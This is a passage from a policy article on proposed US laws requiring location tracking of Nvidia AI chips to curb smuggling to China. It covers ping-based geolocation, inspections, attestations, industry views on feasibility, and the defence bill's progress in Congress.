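The chip is therefore within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so if the whole route is fibre, the limit falls to 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit is safer because someone trying to cheat might use a faster radio link.

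The server also has to verify which chip replied. It can send a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such keys since the Hopper generation, so this would not necessarily require new hardware. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Johor to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen, but the computer would not have the key. If it forwarded the number to Shenzhen and waited for the signature, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The trick would work only if the smuggler extracted the key or found a flaw in the chip's security.

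Network equipment and the chip's own calculations also take time, and every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit. This matters little in Johor, but Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule out a location just over the border. More servers can narrow the area if they are close enough to get fast replies.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet and keep using it for training. Even then, if 2,000 servers in one Malaysian building stopped responding in the same week, BIS would know where to send an inspector. In the New York server case, the government's inspection came about seven months after the largest alleged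 shipments.

A ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Johor without changing the reply time, so tracking cannot replace the November rule's controls on customers.

### What inspections and attestations can show

An inspector can confirm that working servers are in a building on a particular day. The inspector has to switch some of them on, as the dummies in the New York case showed. If 100 of 1,000 servers are dummies, an inspector who tests 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one dummy. But the owner could ship the real machines to China the following week, as DeepSeek's alleged smugglers reportedly did.

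Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. She argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little warning, as they sometimes do at nuclear sites. Her point is sound, since the accused in the New York case allegedly prepared their dummies before the government's visit. The bill allows surprise inspections, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations.

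An attestation is a company's statement that it can account for all its chips. The bill allows attestations from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department trusts. American companies would have to certify that they continuously control the chips, including during repair and disposal. This is practical for a large American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia, but not for a server maker that sells to a Malaysian trader and never sees the machines again. Attestations also depend on the reliability of the people who make them, though prosecutors could use a false one as evidence.

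### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said otherwise. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he summed up the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this."

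Foster has an interest in the bill, and he said Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The association also represents smaller companies that may find tracking harder.

Nvidia's recent actions support Foster's position. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the software for foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips. On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the software helps to detect smuggling but that some customers and countries might not accept it, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

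Basic tracking is therefore probably feasible, at least for Nvidia. It is less certain whether the software would still work if an owner who controls the machine tried to fool it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect.

### The deadlines

Rehman also complains that the bill is too slow. The May 2025 version gave the government 180 days to require basic tracking, and the March 2026 version gave it a year. If the bill passes in December 2026, companies might not have to track their chips until December 2027. The deadline for assessing better methods also slipped, from one year to two. The department could then take another two years to require those methods, and it would no longer have to require them at all. Rehman suspects that industry pressure explains the changes.

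The bill also became somewhat weaker after March. Under the text Rehman quotes, the final rule must require companies to report when they cannot confirm a chip's location, but under Huizenga's June version it only "may" require this. Without such reports, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped responding.

The department needs time to test the methods and consult companies, and it can act before the deadline. But smugglers could move large numbers of chips in a year.

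### Would a ban help Huawei?

Huang told the senators that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad if the government allows it. The industry usually argues that Chinese companies will otherwise buy from Huawei, which would give Huawei money for research and more programmers who know its software. In 2016, Xi made much the same argument for using Chinese products.

Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called Huang's position "totally unacceptable". A fuller reply is that memory supply, not a lack of customers, limits Huawei's production, so if a Blackwell sale is blocked, Huawei can't quickly make an equivalent number of chips. Beijing also promoted Huawei even when Nvidia could sell legally in China.

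Huang was defending only older chips, for which the industry's argument is stronger. The Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to determine whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its own chip efforts, which is the central factual question in this dispute.

### The White House

A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. At the hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill and now claiming to support it.

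President Trump's position on the new bills is less clear. As of July, the administration had not publicly stated its views. On 3 December, a White House spokesman supported the bills' aim without endorsing them, telling Newsweek that the most advanced American chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies".

Senator Jim Banks presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as putting Trump's own restrictions into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This is true of Blackwell chips but less true of the H200, which Trump approved for sale. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

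Trump would find it hard to veto the chip measures because they would be part of the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran, so he will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

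### The November report and the Nvidia affair

All three bills predate the November report and were in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill by mid-July. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that calls for tighter limits were already growing on 12 November, the day Huang resigned. A week later, two days before the report on Chen Yixin's working group, Senator John Kennedy cited the Nvidia affair and alleged smuggling when he asked for cabinet members to testify together, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

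No lawmaker is known to have cited the November report in support of the bills since then. Marketplace attributed the bills' new momentum to Huang's affair and his testimony. The senators' reported questions on 3 December were about smuggling, Nvidia's safeguards and his relationship with Alice Huang. The allegations about her brought the MSS into the debate, but the case for the bills does not depend on whether the working group exists. Their sponsors can point to criminal cases and to the Nvidia chief's admission at the hearing that smugglers are taking servers with Nvidia chips into China.

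### Where the defence bill stands

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the three additions on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders needed, according to Faisal. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described the approval as his first signal of support.

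The chip measures have wider support than the defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version because of its cost and the Iran war. Still, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

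On 4 December negotiators were still expected to release the combined text within days. Both houses must then pass it and send it to the president. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the chip measures have not passed by then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
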